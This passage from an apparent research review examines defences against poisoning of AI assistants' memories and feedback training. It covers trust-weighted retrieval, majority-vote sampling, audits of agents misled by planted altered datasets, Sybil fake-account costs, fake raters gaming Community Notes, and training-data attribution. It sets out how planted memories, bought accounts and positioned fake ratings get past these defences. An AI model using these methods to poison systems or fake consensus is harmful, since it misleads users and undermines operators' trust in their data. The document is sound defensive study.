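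Text filters also remove good memories when nobody is attacking. In *The Price of Safety*, Bhowmik (2026) had a model judge retrieved memories by their text alone, using ordinary conversations with nothing planted in them. The filter dropped only 2.2% of the memories it judged, but 14.9% of questions lost at least one memory. A blind review of 50 dropped memories found a good reason in the text to drop only two. Accuracy did not measurably change, so most of the lost memories were probably not needed.

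Bhowmik's provenance check showed no drawbacks, but only because the software treated every message as the user's own, so the check had nothing to block. Measuring its drawbacks requires a memory with both trusted and untrusted content.

### How much similarity a trust level can outweigh

Aegis ranks memories by a weighted sum:

score = *w*<sub>s</sub> × similarity + *w*<sub>t</sub> × trust + other terms

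Similarity measures how closely a memory's meaning matches the question, with a maximum of 1. Trust is 0 for untrusted content, 0.5 for unknown, 0.7 for internal, 0.85 for privileged and 1 for system content. The other terms include a memory's age and how useful it has been.

Take a trusted memory *T* and an untrusted memory *U* that are equal on the other terms. *T* ranks higher when

*w*<sub>s</sub> sim(*T*) + *w*<sub>t</sub> trust(*T*) > *w*<sub>s</sub> sim(*U*) + *w*<sub>t</sub> trust(*U*).

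Moving the similarities to one side gives

sim(*U*) − sim(*T*) < *w*<sub>t</sub> × (trust(*T*) − trust(*U*)) / *w*<sub>s</sub>.

The right-hand side is the margin, meaning the largest lead in similarity that the trust level can overcome. For internal and untrusted content, the difference in trust is 0.7. The two settings that Karunanidhi tested give these margins:

| Setting | Trust weight | Similarity weight | Margin |
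|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.15 × 0.7 / 0.60 = 0.175 |
| Raised | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.35 × 0.7 / 0.45 = 0.544 |

The planted memories copied the wording of the questions, which gave them a similarity lead of 0.32 over the genuine evidence, well above the default margin. Accuracy was 0.317 with the default weights and 0.300 with the trust term off, a difference that chance easily explains (*p* = 0.80). The lead must have varied between questions, because the default weights moved the planted memories out of first place for 13% of the questions. Planted memories still filled 20% of the retrieved places.

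In the raised setting, where the margin is larger than the attacker's lead, accuracy rose to 0.475 and the planted share of the retrieved text fell to 8.8%.

The same arithmetic can be applied to a question about walk-ins at Harbour Clinic. The similarities here are invented, but the page has the same lead of 0.32 over the user's message about the clinic:

| Memory | Similarity | Trust | Default score | Raised score |
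|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's message that she walked in last month | 0.50 | 0.7 | 0.405 | 0.470 |
| Directory page saying there are no walk-ins | 0.82 | 0 | 0.492 | 0.369 |
| User's message about her penicillin allergy | 0.40 | 0.7 | 0.345 | 0.425 |

With the default weights, the directory page comes first. With the raised weights, it falls below her message about the clinic, as intended. But it also falls below her message about her allergy, which has nothing to do with the question. If the page were correct and she had never mentioned the clinic's policy, the assistant might read 15 irrelevant messages from her and miss the answer.

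Under the raised setting, an untrusted memory cannot outrank an internal memory with a similarity above 0.456, because it would need a similarity above 1. A long history about one person's life may contain enough of these internal memories to fill all 15 places.

### When the true answer comes from an untrusted source

In the first test, every untrusted memory was false and every internal one was genuine. No real system's memory divides this neatly, so Karunanidhi built two more versions. In one, about 19% of the memories were harmless but untrusted, alongside the same planted falsehoods. The other had no planted falsehoods, but the memories containing the true answers were labelled untrusted.

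| Contents of the memory | Accuracy with trust term off | Accuracy with raised weight |
|---|---|---|
| Only the planted falsehoods are untrusted | 0.300 | 0.475 |
| Planted falsehoods and much harmless content are untrusted | 0.317 | 0.700 |
| The true answers are untrusted, with no attack | 0.858 | 0.042 |

The 0.700 result shows that the ranking can help even when most untrusted content is harmless. But the result is a best case, because none of the harmless content was needed to answer the questions. The raised weight removed all the harmless content from the retrieved text, so the model had fewer distractions as well as fewer falsehoods.

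When the true answers were labelled untrusted, the raised weight removed them too, for all 120 questions. The model answered only five correctly. In 96% of cases it responded that it did not have the answer, which is less harmful than stating a falsehood. Still, an operator who labelled a good source untrusted out of caution would have made it useless. Karunanidhi estimates that if 10% of the true answers were labelled untrusted, the system would become unable to answer about 10% of the questions it otherwise could.

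The penalty also suppressed honest text more than the attacker's. At the raised weight, planted memories still took 8.8% of the places in the first test, while untrusted true answers got none in the last test. Attackers write their text to match the question, which people writing ordinary web pages usually don't do.

Singh found a similar drawback in a memory that stores the possible values of a fact with a probability for each, rather than ranking by similarity. Every new report updates those probabilities. A report's reliability, *r*, cannot exceed the rating of its channel, however confidently the report is worded. With two possible values, Singh's update rule multiplies the odds of the reported value by *r*/(1 − *r*). For a channel rated 0.2, this multiplier is at most 0.2/0.8, or one quarter, so a report lowers the probability of the value it reports.

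In Singh's simulation, 50 false reports from such a channel therefore could not overturn four trusted ones. But a true correction from a channel rated 0.3 also counts as evidence against itself. When the correct information came through that channel, accuracy fell from 100% to 54%. The rule treats an untrusted source as usually wrong, when often we do not know how reliable it is. The data were synthetic and Singh assigned the ratings, so the size of the loss may differ elsewhere.

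A fixed threshold has the same problem. In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) assigned trust scores to a medical-records agent's memories and filtered out those with low scores. Depending on the threshold, the filter could reject every entry or miss subtle attacks.

Karunanidhi concludes that no single trust weight works in a sum like this. The attacker's lead in similarity is about as large as the normal spread of similarities in the memory, so a weight large enough to overcome that lead also shuts out honest untrusted content.

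This is plausible, but the experiments tested only two weights above zero. A margin of 0.35 would have exceeded the measured lead of 0.32, but nobody has checked how many true answers from untrusted sources would still be retrieved with it. An attacker who refined the wording might also overcome that margin. The tests used only one memory product, one model for measuring similarity and one model for answering. If another similarity model gave more widely spread scores, a weight between the two tested might work.

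### Limiting the number of untrusted memories

Karunanidhi proposes capping the number of untrusted memories retrieved instead of penalizing them. The system would reserve a limited share of the results for untrusted memories and fill the rest with trusted ones. An attacker could not exceed the limit by matching the question more closely, and a web page with the only true answer could still be retrieved. Karunanidhi has not built or tested this.

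The size of the cap would matter a great deal. A limit of three untrusted memories out of 15 would have changed nothing in the first test, because the attack planted exactly three per question. A limit of one would leave a single falsehood among up to 14 trusted memories, and the model might or might not use it in its answer. If the true answer were also untrusted, the planted memory would probably take the one untrusted slot, since it matches the question better. A cap limits how much untrusted text reaches the model but does not help the system choose between two untrusted claims.

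The closest tested method is Sharma's, which limits the influence of planted memories by random sampling. The system finds 20 candidates, draws five at random and answers from those. It does this five times and returns the majority answer. A single planted memory has a 25% chance of being in each draw. The attack can succeed only if that memory is in at least three of the five draws, which happens about 10% of the time. The attack succeeded in 8% of 450 trials.

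Sampling protects much less against several planted memories. With three planted memories among the 20 candidates, the calculated upper limit on the attacker's success rate rises to 68%. In a smaller memory with 13 candidates, attacks using three planted entries succeeded in 93% of trials. The method also needs five answers for every question, and accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 90% to 85%.

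In Sharma's tests, a model also made the vote easier by first labelling each answer as correct, malicious or neither. An assistant that could recognise malicious answers would not need to vote, so a deployed one would have to group answers by meaning without knowing which were right.

### Five checks before using a dataset

Ranking has to happen in a fraction of a second, so it uses a label assigned earlier. An agent working on a longer task can investigate a source before relying on it. Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026) tested this in *Distributed Denial of Science* with AI agents that do scientific research.

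The researchers took real datasets on five subjects, including hiring discrimination and self-driving car safety, and altered each one to support a false conclusion. They added misleading descriptions and uploaded the altered datasets to data-sharing sites such as GitHub and Kaggle. Three agents, running on Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, then researched each subject without being told to use a particular dataset. The uploads were private, but the researchers' software made them look public to the agents.

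The agents downloaded the altered dataset in 84% of 450 runs. Half of all runs ended with a false finding and no warning about the data, and the agents noticed a problem in only 6%. One agent described an altered dataset as part of a pre-registered study, although there was no such claim in the dataset's description.

Gyevnár and colleagues then tried two remedies in another 450 runs. The simpler one told the agent to act as a careful, critical scientist. The other added an audit with five checks:

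1. Find credible papers that use the dataset.
2. Look at signs of its reputation, such as downloads, stars and citations.
3. Calculate simple statistics and look for impossible or odd values.
4. Compare it with other datasets on the same subject.
5. Consider whether someone may have manipulated it.

| Instructions | Agent used the altered dataset | Agent flagged a problem | False result reached the report, with or without a warning |
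|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 86% | 8% | 77% |
| Careful scientist | 81% | 31% | 55% |
| Careful scientist and audit | 40% | 77% | 9% |

No run with the audit ended in a false finding without a warning, compared with 17% of runs with the scientist instructions alone. The audit also advised against a genuine dataset in three cases, which the researchers count as a false-positive rate of 2%.

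Comparison with other datasets was the strongest predictor of whether an agent would rate a dataset as high-risk, followed by odd statistics. Papers and signs of reputation mattered less. The two most informative checks examined the data itself rather than its source. This fits Karunanidhi's argument about false statements, since comparing datasets brings in the outside evidence that a text screen lacks. For Harbour Clinic, the equivalent would be checking the clinic's own website before repeating information from the directory.

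The audit has not been tested against an attacker who prepares for it. Such an attacker could make smaller changes to a dataset to avoid odd statistics, or upload several datasets that agree with one another. All five subjects were social questions on which the evidence is often disputed, and agents might find it easier to spot a false result in a field with settled facts. Signs of reputation are also easy to fake. Most of the sites in the study count downloads by a dataset's own uploader, and an attacker can open extra accounts to add stars and upvotes.

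## Can provenance tell many independent users from one actor with many accounts?

Provenance records can show that several reports share a source, but they can't prove that reports are independent. This matters whenever a system relies on how many separate sources agree, for example when it treats a repeated claim as confirmed, trains on upvotes or, like Louck's design, requires two independent trusted parties. Anyone who can make one report look like several can fake agreement in such a system.

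### What ten matching reports are worth

Suppose an assistant has no idea whether Harbour Clinic has stopped taking walk-ins, so it starts at 50%, or odds of 1 to 1. Each report it receives is right 60% of the time, whichever answer is true. A report that the clinic has stopped is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 times as likely if this is true as if it is false, so it multiplies the odds by 1.5. Ten independent reports do this ten times:

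1.5¹⁰ ≈ 57.7, and 57.7/(57.7 + 1) ≈ 98%.

If nine of the ten people copied the tenth, they would have repeated her claim whether or not it was true, so their reports leave the odds at 1.5 to 1, or 60%. If the ten reports go back to three separate observations, the odds are 1.5³ ≈ 3.4 to 1, or 77%. Even the 60% assumes that the original report was honest. Someone who would post the claim regardless of the facts provides no evidence, however many accounts repeat it.

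Copying does the same damage when nobody intends to deceive. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues, 2009) gives the example of a premature obituary of Steve Jobs that spread from one source to others.

### Why accounts are a poor way to count people

Douceur (2002), in *The Sybil Attack*, asked whether computers on a network could establish that they were dealing with separate parties when no central authority vouched for anyone. One test is to give every newcomer a task that uses up computing power, such as a hard puzzle. Douceur proved four limits on this approach:

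- An attacker with 50 times the computing power of the weakest honest participant can pass as 50 participants.
- If the tests happen one after another, the attacker can reuse the same computer and create any number of identities.
- If accepted members can vouch for new ones, a group of attackers as large as the required number of vouchers can admit unlimited fakes.
- If honest members run their tests at different times, even a weak attacker can show a different identity to each group of them. With 1,000 honest members and five vouchers required, that gives the attacker 200 identities.

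Avoiding all four would require participants with nearly equal resources and simultaneous tests across the whole system, which Douceur considers unrealistic on a large scale.

An assistant's operator is already a central authority because it issues the accounts, but an account shows only that somebody passed the sign-up check. If that check is a code sent to a phone, the operator is relying on phone companies to limit how many numbers one person can get, and vendors sell verifications that get around that limit. According to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025), the average price of a phone verification for a fake account was $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards cost more and buyers have to show photo ID. When the researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts,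 they succeeded 21% of the time with one large vendor and over 90% of the time with another.

Hillel and colleagues' main attack on feedback training used 200 poisoned ratings. Buying 200 verified accounts, one for each rating, would cost $52 at the average US price, although accounts on a particular assistant might cost more.

Operators can make accounts more expensive or harder to get, but these measures also burden honest users. A $5 fee per account would cost the attacker another $1,000, which a company promoting a product could easily afford. Many people with a single correction to report would not pay the fee. A minimum account age would keep out new users, but an attacker could get around it by opening the accounts early.

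Checking identity documents is more effective but slower. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* describes certification by a trusted authority as the only approach that could eliminate the attack completely. It adds that someone has to ensure each person gets only one certificate, which in practice means a manual or in-person check. It also says that stolen certificates have to be found and cancelled.

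A certificate could in principle prove that its holder is a distinct person without revealing her name. It would still need the same check for duplicates, and it would not show that she formed her own opinion. If a company pays ten people to post the same claim, their reports are not independent even though they come from distinct people.

### Copied mistakes

When an operator can't establish who its contributors are, it can still look for signs of copying in their contributions. Teachers suspect copying when two students hand in the same wrong answer. *Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) turned this idea into a formula for websites that list facts.

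Suppose two directories each list phone numbers for ten clinics. With one of the paper's settings, an independent directory gets 20% of its entries wrong, there are 100 possible wrong values for each entry, and a copier copies 80% of its entries. The chance that two independent directories give the same wrong number is 0.2 × 0.2/100 = 0.0004. If one copies from the other, the chance is about 0.16, or 400 times as high. Two independent directories both give the correct number 64% of the time, compared with 76.8% if one is a copier, which is only 1.2 times as high. An entry on which they differ is a fifth as likely with copying. Multiplying these ratios gives

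odds of copying = prior odds × 1.2ᵗ × 400ᶠ × 0.2ᵈ,

where *t* is the number of correct entries they share, *f* the number of identical mistakes and *d* the number of differences. Starting from a 20% chance that the directories are connected, the formula gives:

| Correct entries shared | Identical mistakes | Differences | Probability of copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 3 | 0.7% |
| 6 | 1 | 3 | 70% |
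| 10 | 0 | 0 | 61% |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 99.8% |

One shared mistake raises the probability from under 1% to 70%. The 61% for two perfect lists depends heavily on the assumed error rate, and falls to 23% if directories usually get only 2% of entries wrong.

Using the formula requires knowing which entries are wrong, and finding that out requires knowing which sources are copies. Dong and colleagues' method alternates between estimating the two until the estimates stop changing. It then counts a probable copy as a fraction of a vote. Ten sources that are certainly connected, with 80% copying, count as 1.25 votes. In the earlier calculation, that would put the claim about Harbour Clinic at about 62% instead of 98%.

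Dong and colleagues tried this on author lists from 877 online bookstores. For 100 books whose covers they could check, a majority vote was right for 71% of them. Allowing for copying raised this to 83%, and the best version, which also accounted for each store's accuracy and similar spellings, reached 89%.

They also simulated attackers trying to replace a true value in a system with 25 other sources. When the false sources copied one another exactly, even 1,000 of them failed. When each one copied half its other entries and filled in the rest at random, six were enough. Four were enough when the source they copied was perfectly accurate on everything except the target. Attackers who copied such an accurate source needed more than 700 false sources to change five facts. The method therefore works best against attackers who are careless or want to change many facts at once.

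The method also works better on phone numbers than on walk-in policies. An identical mistake multiplies the odds by about 400 for a phone number with 100 possible wrong values, but only by about 8 for a walk-in policy with two. The method is weaker still on yes-or-no claims, which have only one possible wrong value.

### Timing, wording and shared infrastructure

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025) explains that investigators of fake accounts usually look for activity that is too similar to be a coincidence. Alethea's *One Network, Three Ballots* (2026) shows which similarities exposed a recent campaign by Doppelgänger, a Russian influence operation. More than 50 accounts, all created on 6 or 7 September 2026, posed as Israeli and French voters and each posted once on X, in bursts timed to the second. More than 1,000 other accounts, most created in bulk on 5 October, then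 spread the posts. The links went through 16 disposable web domains, all of which led through one redirect server to three cloned news sites.

Comparing wording would have missed much of this. The accounts that spread the posts added no text of their own, so keyword searches did not find them. Each account posted about once every 14 minutes, which is hardly suspicious alone, but together they posted about 80 times a minute. Their creation dates, exact posting times and shared server connected them.

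Shared upstream sources are easier to find if the system stores derivation links. An assistant might have three memories about Harbour Clinic, from a forum, a map listing and an email. If the links from all three lead back to the same directory page, the operator can count them as one report without statistical analysis.

### Agreement between people who usually disagree

Another approach is to require support from different kinds of people. Community Notes, on the social network X, lets users write short corrections to misleading posts and rate one another's notes. It shows a note publicly only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful. Meta, TikTok and Google have similar systems.

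Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, describe the core of the scoring. Each rating is 1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful or 0 for not helpful, and the software models it as

rating ≈ μ + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ.

Here μ is the average rating and *i*ᵤ is how generously user *u* rates. The terms *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ place the user and the note on a scale of viewpoints, which usually corresponds to political left and right. The term *i*ₙ is the note's helpfulness after allowing for viewpoint. The software chooses the values that best fit all the ratings, with a penalty for large values, and a note generally needs an *i*ₙ above 0.40.

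For example, suppose 90 users at +0.5 on the scale rate a note helpful and ten users at −0.5 rate it not helpful. Let μ + *i*ᵤ be 0.3 for everyone. Ignoring the penalty, the best-fitting line goes from 0 at −0.5 to 1 at +0.5, so a neutral user would give 0.5. Subtracting 0.3 leaves *i*ₙ = 0.2, so the note fails even though 90% of raters rated it helpful.

If an attacker adds ten more helpful votes at +0.5, nothing changes, because the average at +0.5 is already 1. But ten fake accounts voting helpful at −0.5 raise the average on that side to 0.5. A neutral user would then give 0.75, *i*ₙ becomes 0.45, and the note passes. An attacker can choose an account's position, since it depends only on how the account has rated other notes. Selvam and colleagues simulated this kind of attack with 100 fake accounts, which each rated 100 existing notes and ended up spread across most of the scale.

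They then calculated how many extra ratings real notes would need to pass. Among notes with below-median scores, 7% to 10.7% needed fewer than ten, depending on how extreme the fake accounts could be. Among notes in the bottom quarter, at most 1% did. Using ten accounts would cost about $30.50, counting a $3 monthly phone plan for each account and a few seconds of work for each rating. They also found that a "not helpful" rating can raise a note's score if it comes from the far end of the supporters' own side, because it tilts the fitted line.

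These figures apply to the core formula alone. X also looks for accounts that repeatedly rate the same notes, and it checks scores with the most active 0.1% of raters left out. After this research, X added a safeguard that recalculates each note's score from ratings it had requested from contributors and blocks the note if the result is much lower. An attacker can't choose which accounts X asks, so if X asked 1% of accounts, the attacker would need about 100 times as many. The seven researchers, four of whom work on Community Notes, did not measure how often the attack would succeed against the complete system.

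Attackers can also use ratings to hide good notes. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, ran X's published code on simulated raters. Once about 12% of the raters consistently marked down notes they considered helpful, no helpful notes appeared. The filter that removes unreliable raters stopped working at that point because the bad raters had shifted the consensus it compared them with. Even without bad raters, the strict standard kept more than 40% of helpful notes hidden in the simulations designed to resemble real rating patterns.

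An assistant's operator would find this method hard to copy. X's data contained about 69 ratings per note, whereas a private answer from an assistant usually gets one rating at most, so the operator would first have to group answers that make the same claim. Users on the left and right also have no particular reason to disagree about Harbour Clinic, and both groups might have read the same altered directory, so support from both would be weak evidence that a claim about the clinic is true.

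### Fake crowds that look real, and real crowds that look fake

AI makes it easier to avoid the patterns that investigators look for. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* describes groups of AI agents that keep stable identities, work towards a shared goal and vary their tone and content. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) reserves the word "swarm" for systems that act with some autonomy, and excludes people who use AI to run many accounts themselves. The distinction doesn't matter for counting independent reports, because one party controls all the accounts in both cases.

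Such networks are already in use. The Jerusalem Post's *NYT* (2026), an article about a New York Times investigation, reports that groups in China, Iran and Israel used AI agents, powered by free Chinese models, to open and run thousands of fake accounts. One Israeli company, IntelEye, bought 10,000 accounts, of which about 1,000 worked. Its agents posted both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu. IntelEye says this was defensive research and that the comments had little success. Still, an attacker would need accounts with a history on both sides of a dispute to fool a system like Community Notes.

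One actor can also invent different kinds of source. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (2026) describes two operations, one Russian and one Iranian, that used made-up journalists and a think tank. A provenance record could list the journalists and the think tank as separate contributors.

The evidence that these campaigns persuade people is weak, and Doppelgänger's posts drew little genuine engagement. But a campaign aimed at an assistant's training would not need to persuade anyone, because its fake ratings would affect the training directly.

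Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue in *IO Factory* that investigators can no longer recognise such campaigns from single messages or accounts, and should study how accounts divide roles, react to feedback and reach the same audiences over time. They built a simulated social network of up to 100,000 agents that records every step from a planned message to the users who saw it. Researchers could use it to test detection methods, since they would know which accounts were fake. The simulation does not show how well those methods would work on a real platform.

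Honest people often behave alike. If the local paper reports that Harbour Clinic is turning people away, dozens of readers may repeat its headline within an hour, some of them from the same hospital Wi-Fi. If the paper is wrong, they will all repeat the mistake. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that outdated values are common errors, so two sites with the same old phone number may have no connection.

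Even an accurate detector would flag many honest users. If 500 of 100,000 accounts were fake, a detector that catches 95% of fake accounts and wrongly flags 2% of honest ones would flag 475 fake accounts and 1,990 honest ones. About four out of five flagged accounts would belong to real users, so suspending them all would be unfair. Counting their matching reports as one would do much less harm, and it would usually be correct, because real users who repeat the same headline are not independent sources either.

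### What the record has to contain

Each method needs particular information, and an attacker with enough time can falsify or avoid most of it.

| Field | What it can reveal | How an attacker can avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Contributor identifier that stays the same across items | Accounts that repeatedly act together | Use each account once |
| Account creation date and type of verification | Accounts opened in bulk | Open accounts gradually, months ahead |
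| Exact time of arrival | Synchronised activity | Add random delays |
| Network address | Accounts run from one place | Route traffic through mobile networks |
| Original wording and full link path | Copied text, shared websites and servers | Have a model vary the text, and use separate servers |
| Derivation links | Items with the same upstream source | Repeat the claim without naming its source |
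| The contributor's other claims and ratings | Shared mistakes, and who usually disagrees | Build up a false history |
| Whether the operator asked for the rating | Volunteers who target one item | Control a large share of all accounts |

The sample records shown earlier for Harbour Clinic contained a contributor, a time and a derivation link. They had no creation date or network address, and nothing to show whether the operator had asked for the contribution.

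The operator also cannot get some of this information. The directory's owner knows when "quayside77" opened its account and where it logged in from, but an assistant that reads the page sees at most the name. Similarly, derivation links don't cover what happened before content entered the system. If ten users read the altered directory and each tells the assistant in her own words that the clinic has stopped taking walk-ins, the system will record ten contributors, ten original messages and no common source.

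## Can a belief trained into a model be traced to the users who taught it?

A model's weights don't record where a fact came from. If a model learns from upvotes that Harbour Clinic has stopped taking walk-ins, even an operator with a complete log of them has to estimate which ones taught it that. Current estimates are more reliable for large groups of training examples than for single ones, so an operator has a realistic chance of tracing a false belief to a batch of feedback, but usually not to one person.

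### Training again without one example

Training-data attribution covers methods that estimate which training examples caused a model to give a certain output. Most of them try to predict the leave-one-out effect, which is how much the output would change if the developer removed one example and trained the model again:

effect(*z*) = *f*(θ without *z*) − *f*(θ)

Here θ is the trained weights, *z* is the example, and *f* is any number that describes the model's behaviour. A common choice for *f* is the loss on an answer, −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gives that answer. Suppose the model has an 80% probability of answering that Harbour Clinic has stopped taking walk-ins, and this falls to 60% after the developer removes one vote and retrains. The loss rises from 0.22 to 0.51, so the leave-one-out effect of that vote is 0.29.

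Measuring this for 10,000 votes would take 10,000 training runs. Influence functions avoid the extra runs by calculating what would happen if one example counted slightly less. They come from the statistics of the 1970s, and Koh and Liang adapted them to neural networks in 2017. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the formula as

influence(*z*, *q*) = ∇L(*q*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(*z*),

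where *q* is the question together with the answer under investigation. The formula has three factors, which are easiest to read from right to left:

- **∇L(*z*)** is the gradient of the training example. It has one number for each weight, showing how the loss on the example would change if that weight increased slightly.
- **H⁻¹** is the inverse of the Hessian, a table that describes how sharply the average training loss curves as the weights change. Where the curve is steep, the other examples hold the weights in place, so removing one example moves them very little. Where it is flat, they move further.
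- **∇L(*q*)ᵀ** is the gradient of the answer. Multiplying by it shows how much the shift in the weights matters for this answer.

In an invented example, a model has two weights and 1,000 training examples. The gradient of the loss on one vote is (0.6, 0.2), and the loss has a curvature of 2 for the first weight and 0.5 for the second. Dividing each part of the gradient by the curvature for that weight gives (0.3, 0.4). If the gradient of the loss on the answer is (1, 2), the vote's influence is 0.3 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.1. Dividing by the number of examples gives 0.0011, the predicted rise in the loss on the answer if the vote were removed. A positive influence means the vote made the answer more likely.

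The formula assumes that training ended at a true minimum of the loss, where the loss rises in every direction. Large models rarely meet this condition because developers stop training before reaching it. Sindlinger and colleagues add that even the exact leave-one-out effect is unstable, since two training runs on the same data can differ by chance.

### Shortcuts for large models

The Hessian has one row and one column for each weight, so for a model with a billion weights it would contain 10¹⁸ numbers. Nobody can store and invert a matrix that large, and the main methods differ in how they avoid doing so. Several of these methods, including the one *TRAK* (2023) introduced, date from before 2025 but remain the standard points of comparison.

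| Method | How it simplifies the problem |
|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | Leaves out the Hessian and compares the two gradients directly |
| TRAK | Shortens each gradient by random projection and estimates the curvature from the shortened versions |
| TrackStar | Also shortens gradients, estimates the curvature in separate blocks and scales all gradients to the same length |
| EK-FAC | Approximates each layer's part of the Hessian by combining two much smaller tables, then applies a correction |
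| Methods that follow the training run | Add up the effects of an example over many training steps instead of examining only the finished model |

The computing power these methods need is falling. In *dattri-LLM*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran several of them on models with up to 110 billion parameters, using four graphics processors. Their software can also save gradients while a model trains. Running these methods requires access to the weights and the training data, so outsiders can't use them on a closed commercial model.

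Methods that follow the training run seem well suited to an operator with good logs, because they use the actual order of the examples. TracIn, from 2020, compares gradients at several saved copies of the model and adds up the results. Later methods calculate how a small change at one step would affect every later step. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* that these calculations were based on a simpler training procedure than developers normally use. Correcting this brought the estimates closer to the results of retraining. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement in ranking, the score for Llama 3.2-1B rose from 0.33 to 0.67 at the lowest learning rate they tested.

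Small errors still build up over a long training run. *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) compared a method of this kind with retraining, using small models trained to do arithmetic. Scores for a full run agreed with retraining at only 0.17 to 0.22, which is near chance, while scores for 100 training steps of a larger model agreed at 0.86 to 0.99.

Even an accurate score may apply to only one training run. When Lee and colleagues changed the random seed or other training settings, the ranking of individual blocks of text bore almost no relation to the earlier one, although the patterns for whole categories of text did carry over. If rankings of individual feedback votes are just as unstable, a vote may rank as the "most influential" for a claim partly because of the order in which the developer shuffled the data, which would be a poor reason to blame the person who cast it.

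The choice of method also affects which training examples a trace identifies. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven models. Methods based on gradients, the model's internal states, text embeddings and shared words agreed little with one another about which examples mattered. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) found that no method was best at every task.

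### Searching the training data for the same words

A simpler approach is to search the training data for text that resembles the answer. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, built a tool that does this for OLMo, a family of models whose training data is public. It works in five steps:

1. Find the longest passages in the answer that appear word for word in the training data.
2. Keep the passages least likely to occur by chance, which are usually long or contain rare words.
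3. Fetch up to ten documents for each passage.
4. Merge overlapping passages and repeated documents.
5. Rank the documents with BM25, a standard search formula that rewards shared words, especially rare ones.

A sorted index lets the tool search 4.6 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) in about 4.5 seconds per answer. In one example, OLMo writes that the Space Needle "was built for the 1962 World Fair", and the reader can open training documents that contain the same phrase.

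Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn that a match does not mean the document caused the answer, because the model might have learned the fact from a differently worded document that the search missed. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that OLMoTrace often fails to rank the true source of a longer passage of code first after someone renames the variables, because every new name interrupts the match. Attackers who vary their wording could defeat exact matching in the same way.

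Text matching is even less useful for feedback, because the user only rates an answer that the model wrote. A search of the feedback data for "Harbour Clinic no longer takes walk-in patients" would match upvoted and downvoted answers equally well.

### One document or fifty

To test attribution, researchers need to know where a model learned something. For *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore trained Qwen3.5-4B, an open model, on invented facts. These were documents about made-up functions that always return the same value, and on made-up rules for sorting objects. The model could have learned these facts only from the training documents. They then asked the model about each fact in a new format and had each attribution method rank all the training documents.

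They measured recall: if *N* documents teach a fact, recall is the share of those documents that appear in the method's top *N*. For the invented functions, it fell as more documents taught the same fact:

| Method | One document per fact | Fifty documents per fact |
|---|---|---|
| TRAK | About 0.9 | Below 0.1 |
| EK-FAC | 0.70 | 0.45 |

The other gradient-based methods did badly throughout. When the researchers added irrelevant documents in the same format as the questions, TRAK's recall fell to nearly zero. BM25 did well, but mainly because each invented function had a unique name for it to match. In earlier benchmarks, neither BM25 nor influence functions consistently beat the other.

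Yu and colleagues traced much of the problem to the way the methods score a document. Usually only a few tokens in a document state the fact, but the standard score averages over all of them. The standard loss also gives the least weight to tokens the model already predicts well. Its gradient is related to that of another loss, the negative log odds, by

∇(−ln *p*) = (1 − *p*) × ∇(−ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)]).

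If the model predicts the key word with probability *p* = 99%, the factor 1 − *p* shrinks that word's gradient to a hundredth. Once the model has learned a fact well, the key word's gradient is therefore small even in the documents the model learned the fact from.

The researchers changed the loss to the negative log odds and averaged only the highest-scoring tokens in each document. In one test with fifty documents per fact and many distracting documents, these changes raised the recall of plain gradient similarity from 0.01 to 1.00. Across six methods, the average gain ranged from 35 to 72 percentage points.

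They also tested the new loss on an older benchmark of real facts. They removed the documents that each method ranked highest, retrained the model and measured how much its accuracy on those facts fell. The largest removal lowered accuracy by 8% with TRAK's original ranking and by 40% with the new loss, so the new ranking had found documents that mattered far more to the model's accuracy on those facts.

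This is encouraging for an operator looking for repeated teaching, but the answers in the main benchmark were only one token long and each model had learned from a small, specialised dataset. The best number of tokens to keep also differed between tasks, and an operator investigating a real claim would have no answer key for choosing it.

### Facts that survive without their sources

Sindlinger and colleagues tested influence functions on models trained from scratch. They trained one model on a full text collection and another on the same collection without the sentences that supported certain facts. If only the first model learned a fact, it presumably did so from the removed sentences. The researchers then checked whether influence functions ranked those sentences highly.

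For facts such as "Warsaw is the capital of Poland", the researchers removed every sentence that named both Warsaw and Poland. They also removed sentences that named only one of the two, unless that name was very common. They tested only facts whose two names appeared together at least ten times:

| Training text | Facts tested | Known by the full model | Known after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
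| Common Corpus, 5.6 billion tokens | 601 | 18.8% | 15.1% |
| Wikipedia, 4.8 billion tokens | 3,221 | 20.5% | 17.3% |

The small falls of 3.7 and 3.2 points hide larger changes. The full Common Corpus model got about 113 of the 601 facts right, and the filtered model got 52 of those wrong. But the filtered model got about 30 facts right that the full model got wrong. Sindlinger and colleagues suggest that removing sentences about Warsaw, for example, made the model less likely to give it as a wrong answer to questions about other capitals.

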